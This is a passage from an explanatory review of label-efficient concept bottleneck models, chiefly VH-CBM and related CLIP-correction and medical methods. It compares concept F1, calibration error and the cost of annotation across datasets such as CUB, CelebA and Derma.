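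| Distance from the labelled photograph | Predicted value | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

VH-CBM combines many such labels and also learns the default value. If a concept has mutually exclusive values, such as floor colours, VH-CBM converts their scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so strong evidence for a red floor lowers the probability of a blue one.

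VH-CBM doesn't use the concept's name in these calculations, so it avoids the common errors in matching phrases to pictures. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for images with and without a concept and found failure rates of 40–50%, with images that lacked the concept often scoring higher. But VH-CBM still depends on the image features, so two photographs with nearly the same vector get nearly the same concept scores, even if only one shows a black wing.

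### Results with 340 labelled images

Debole and colleagues started with 40 fully labelled images, then added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds. In each round, they drew 95 images and labelled only the concepts about which the Gaussian processes were most uncertain. On CelebA, they labelled 2,340 of the 3,705 image–concept pairs per round. The final number of labels was equivalent to 340 fully labelled images, but those labels could be spread across up to 515 images.

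The table shows concept F1, averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers for each concept. A model that always answered "no" would score about 0.45. Derma is the skin-lesion dataset, whose seven concepts are lesion types.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
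| Expert-supervised CBM, 340 images | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Expert-supervised CBM, all images | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

VH-CBM predicts concepts more accurately than the VLM-supervised models on every dataset. Its advantage is largest on Shapes3d, where the 340 expert-labelled images are only 0.71% of the training set. On CUB, 340 images are 7% of the training set, and VH-CBM with CLIP is only slightly ahead of VLG-CBM. On CelebA, VH-CBM remains well below the fully labelled CBM.

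On CUB, VH-CBM with DINOv3 beats the fully labelled CBM, probably because that CBM uses a smaller backbone, ResNet-18. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show how much the missing labels reduce performance.

As well as learning more accurate concepts, VH-CBM classified better than the best VLM-supervised model on every dataset except CelebA. Its task F1 was 0.98–0.99 on Shapes3d (compared with 0.96), 0.97–0.98 on CelebA (0.99), 0.67–0.69 on Derma (0.57) and 0.80–0.88 on CUB (0.67).

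The Derma results also suggest why CLIP-based concepts fail on skin lesions. LaBo's concept ROC area is close to chance, while VH-CBM, which uses CLIP's image vectors and expert labels, reaches 0.88. The image vectors must therefore contain much more information about lesion types than LaBo extracts by comparing them with phrases.

### How much the method adds to the labels

To test whether expert labels would improve the concepts with any reasonable method, Debole and colleagues also trained linear probes, linear classifiers that predict each concept from the image features. With DINOv3 features, the probes matched or slightly outperformed VH-CBM on CelebA and Derma. VH-CBM did better in the other six combinations of dataset and backbone.

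This comparison favours VH-CBM, because it selected which concepts to have labelled while the probe received randomly chosen images. When both used random images, VH-CBM outperformed the probe in only four of the eight combinations. Much of the improvement over VLM-supervised models therefore comes from the expert labels and the image features rather than the Gaussian processes.

Choosing uncertain concepts to label did not help consistently either. Compared with random selection, it raised VH-CBM's final concept F1 by 0.01 to 0.03 with CLIP, but with DINOv3 the score was slightly lower on three datasets and the same on CUB. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* reports that asking about uncertain concepts can prevent reasoning shortcuts with fewer labels, but warns that some models' uncertainty estimates are uninformative. A model can be confidently wrong about a female bird if the bird's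 vector is close to those of many labelled males.

CUB may again make the concepts look better than they are. A random sample of 340 training images would include about 165 of the 200 species. If every image is given the majority concept labels for its species, one labelled photograph provides all the concept labels for that species, and VH-CBM can pass them on to similar-looking birds without using the wing or the belly.

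### What partial annotation costs

The amount of labelling work depends on how many judgements each image needs, as well as on the number of images. Labelling 340 images takes 340 diagnoses on Derma but 38,080 judgements on CUB, which has 112 concepts. That is still far fewer than the roughly 540,000 needed for the whole CUB training set.

The experiments also used concept labels beyond the budgeted 340 images. Debole and colleagues chose the training settings by concept F1 on separate validation sets, which contain about 1,000 images for Derma, 1,200 for CUB and 5,000 each for Shapes3d and CelebA. A user with only 340 labelled images would have to set some aside for validation or accept default settings.

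Computation is a smaller drawback. Fitting the Gaussian processes took about 2 minutes per round on Derma and 45 minutes on CUB and CelebA. VH-CBM also has to run CLIP or DINOv3 on every new image.

### Calibration of concept scores

A concept score is calibrated if we can read it as a probability. For example, about 80% of photographs with a score of 0.8 for "black wing" should show a black wing. Users can tell from calibrated scores which ones need checking, since a score of 0.55 should be wrong much more often than one of 0.99.

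Debole and colleagues measured it with the empirical cumulative calibration error (ECCE). They sorted the n images by score and calculated a running total:

C_k = (1/n) × Σ (true value − score), summed over the k lowest scores

The true value is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The ECCE is the difference between the highest and lowest values of this total, which starts at 0. Here is an invented example with four photographs:

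| Score for "black wing" | True value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.00 |

The ECCE is 0.15, even though a cut-off of 0.5 gives the right answer for every photograph. The next table shows the results for the four datasets, and lower values are better.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
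| Label-free CBM | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Expert-supervised CBM, all images | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Linear probe on CLIP, 340 images | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Full annotation did not produce calibrated scores. On Shapes3d, the expert-supervised CBM has a concept F1 of 0.99 but an ECCE of 0.38. Only about 12% of the concepts are present in each picture, so an error this large is possible only if absent concepts score far too high, at about 0.4 or more on average. The model gives the right answers, but a user who read its scores as probabilities would think that many absent concepts had close to a 50% chance of being present. Debole and colleagues gave rare concepts extra weight in training when a dataset was imbalanced, which may have contributed to the high scores.

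VH-CBM's advantage over the linear probe is clearer in calibration than in concept accuracy, at least on CelebA and CUB. The calibration comparison with VLM-supervised models is less fair. LaBo's scores are CLIP similarities, which are not meant to be probabilities. A designer with 340 labelled images could rescale the scores, but Debole and colleagues did not include a rescaled version.

### An earlier attempt with contrastive learning

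In 2024, Selvaraj and colleagues used expert labels to correct CLIP's scores instead of replacing them. Their method adds a trainable linear layer to CLIP's image encoder. Each concept score is the sum of CLIP's usual similarity and this layer's output. Training minimises three losses together:

- a concept loss on the images with expert labels
- a task loss on the class predictions
- a contrastive loss, which makes the concept scores of two images from the same class similar and pushes apart those from different classes

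For images i and j from the same class, the contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(sim(C_i, C_j)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(C_i, C_m)/τ) ]

where C_i is the list of concept scores for image i, sim is the cosine similarity, τ controls how sharply the loss separates the images, and m runs over all images in the batch except i.

| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Concept accuracy (CLIP / new method) | Class accuracy (CLIP / new method) |
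|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 9 | 24.43% / 63.53% | 75.84% / 81.45% |
| RIVAL | 8 | 58.85% / 77.48% | 95.63% / 98.47% |
| AwA2 | 10 | 49.02% / 81.13% | 90.14% / 93.20% |

The method raised concept accuracy by an average of 29.95 points and class accuracy by 3.84. CLIP had described the orange and black bird as orange almost everywhere, but with the method, the bird's highest-scoring concepts included a black wing and a black nape.

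These gains reflect both the labels and the method, because the CLIP baseline used no concept labels. In a fairer test, Selvaraj and colleagues gave the same labels to a version of LaBo with some trainable CLIP layers. Class accuracy was similar, but their method had higher concept accuracy, especially with few labels.

Nine images per class across 200 species add up to 1,800 images, or 30% of CUB's concept labels, which is more than the per-class number may suggest. A concept accuracy of 63.53% may still be low for a dataset in which most concepts are absent from any given image.

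The contrastive loss could also make some concepts less accurate. It pulls the scores of a female without a black crown towards those of a male with one, because both belong to the same species. This adds class information to the scores, which helps classification but also encourages the model to predict what is typical of a species.

### Medical models with few concept labels

Several recent methods for medical images also work with few concept labels. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) proposes a model that uses general medical knowledge instead of a VLM. For patients without concept labels, the training loss compares the average predicted concepts in each class with known frequencies, such as how often malignant tumours have spiculated (spiky) edges. The same knowledge sets the starting weights of the final layer.

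With 10% of the concept labels, this raised the mean area under the ROC curve for concepts from 0.619 to 0.741 for breast masses, from 0.650 to 0.787 for breast calcifications and from 0.597 to 0.642 for lung nodules. Without expert labels, VLMs designed for these kinds of scans scored about 0.50, no better than guessing.

The frequencies in these tests came from the concept labels of all training patients, so the model indirectly used more than 10% of the labels. But frequencies that the researchers set by hand from general medical knowledge also helped. Averaged over label shares from 0 to 20%, the area under the ROC curve for breast masses was 0.585 without frequencies, 0.681 with the hand-set ones and 0.716 with those from the data.

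A model can achieve a higher concept ROC area without detecting the concept. Suppose half the tumours are malignant, and 60% of malignant tumours and 10% of benign ones have spiculated edges. A score that perfectly separated malignant from benign tumours but ignored their edges would have a ROC area of 0.77 for "spiculated". It could also match the known frequencies exactly by giving 0.6 to every malignant tumour and 0.1 to every benign one. Measuring the ROC area separately for malignant and benign tumours would reveal this.

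Other methods copy concept labels from similar images. Hu et al. (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave unlabelled images provisional labels this way and added a loss that aligns images with their concepts. With 10% of the data labelled, concept accuracy averaged only 2.44% below the best fully supervised baseline across four datasets.

*Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy can hide poor results for rare concepts. Its model, HyperCBM, also copies labels from similar images, giving more weight to closer ones. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs with 22 concepts, HyperCBM reached 88.3% concept accuracy with 10% of the labels, but its area under the ROC curve for concepts was only 0.55. With all the labels, the area rose only to 0.62,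 so the concepts were unreliable even then.

*CBVLM* (2025) uses a few annotated examples without training. It prompts a large VLM to predict whether each concept is present, then to classify the image based on those predictions. On four medical datasets, it outperformed CBMs and other supervised models. However, if the VLM is also given the image during classification, the predicted class may not depend on the concept predictions.

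Designers could also make training less sensitive to wrong labels. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a loss that preserved concept quality better than the usual one, even when 40% of the labels were flipped. But these flips were random, whereas VLMs tend to make consistent errors.

### Leakage, spurious cues and new vocabularies

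Debole and colleagues did not measure leakage in VH-CBM or test how the model responds to corrections. Leakage is possible because the model's final layer receives continuous concept scores computed from rich image features. On CelebA, VH-CBM with CLIP has a higher task F1 than the fully labelled CBM (0.98 against 0.96), although its concepts are less accurate. The higher F1 could come from the stronger backbone or from class information hidden in the scores. Debole and colleagues suggest adding losses that discourage entanglement in future work.

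They also did not test VH-CBM on data with a known spurious cue. If 5% of the training images break a link between wings and backgrounds, a random sample of 340 would contain only about 17 of them. Choosing the concepts the model is most uncertain about might find more, but only if it is uncertain about those images. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have barely studied whether VLM-supervised CBMs use the right part of the image, and their method does not resolve this question.

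All the tests of VH-CBM used vocabularies that already had expert labels. Fully labelling 340 images with VLG-CBM's 723 phrases for CUB would take about 246,000 judgements. Even experts could not label concepts that can't be seen in an image, such as "a loud caw".
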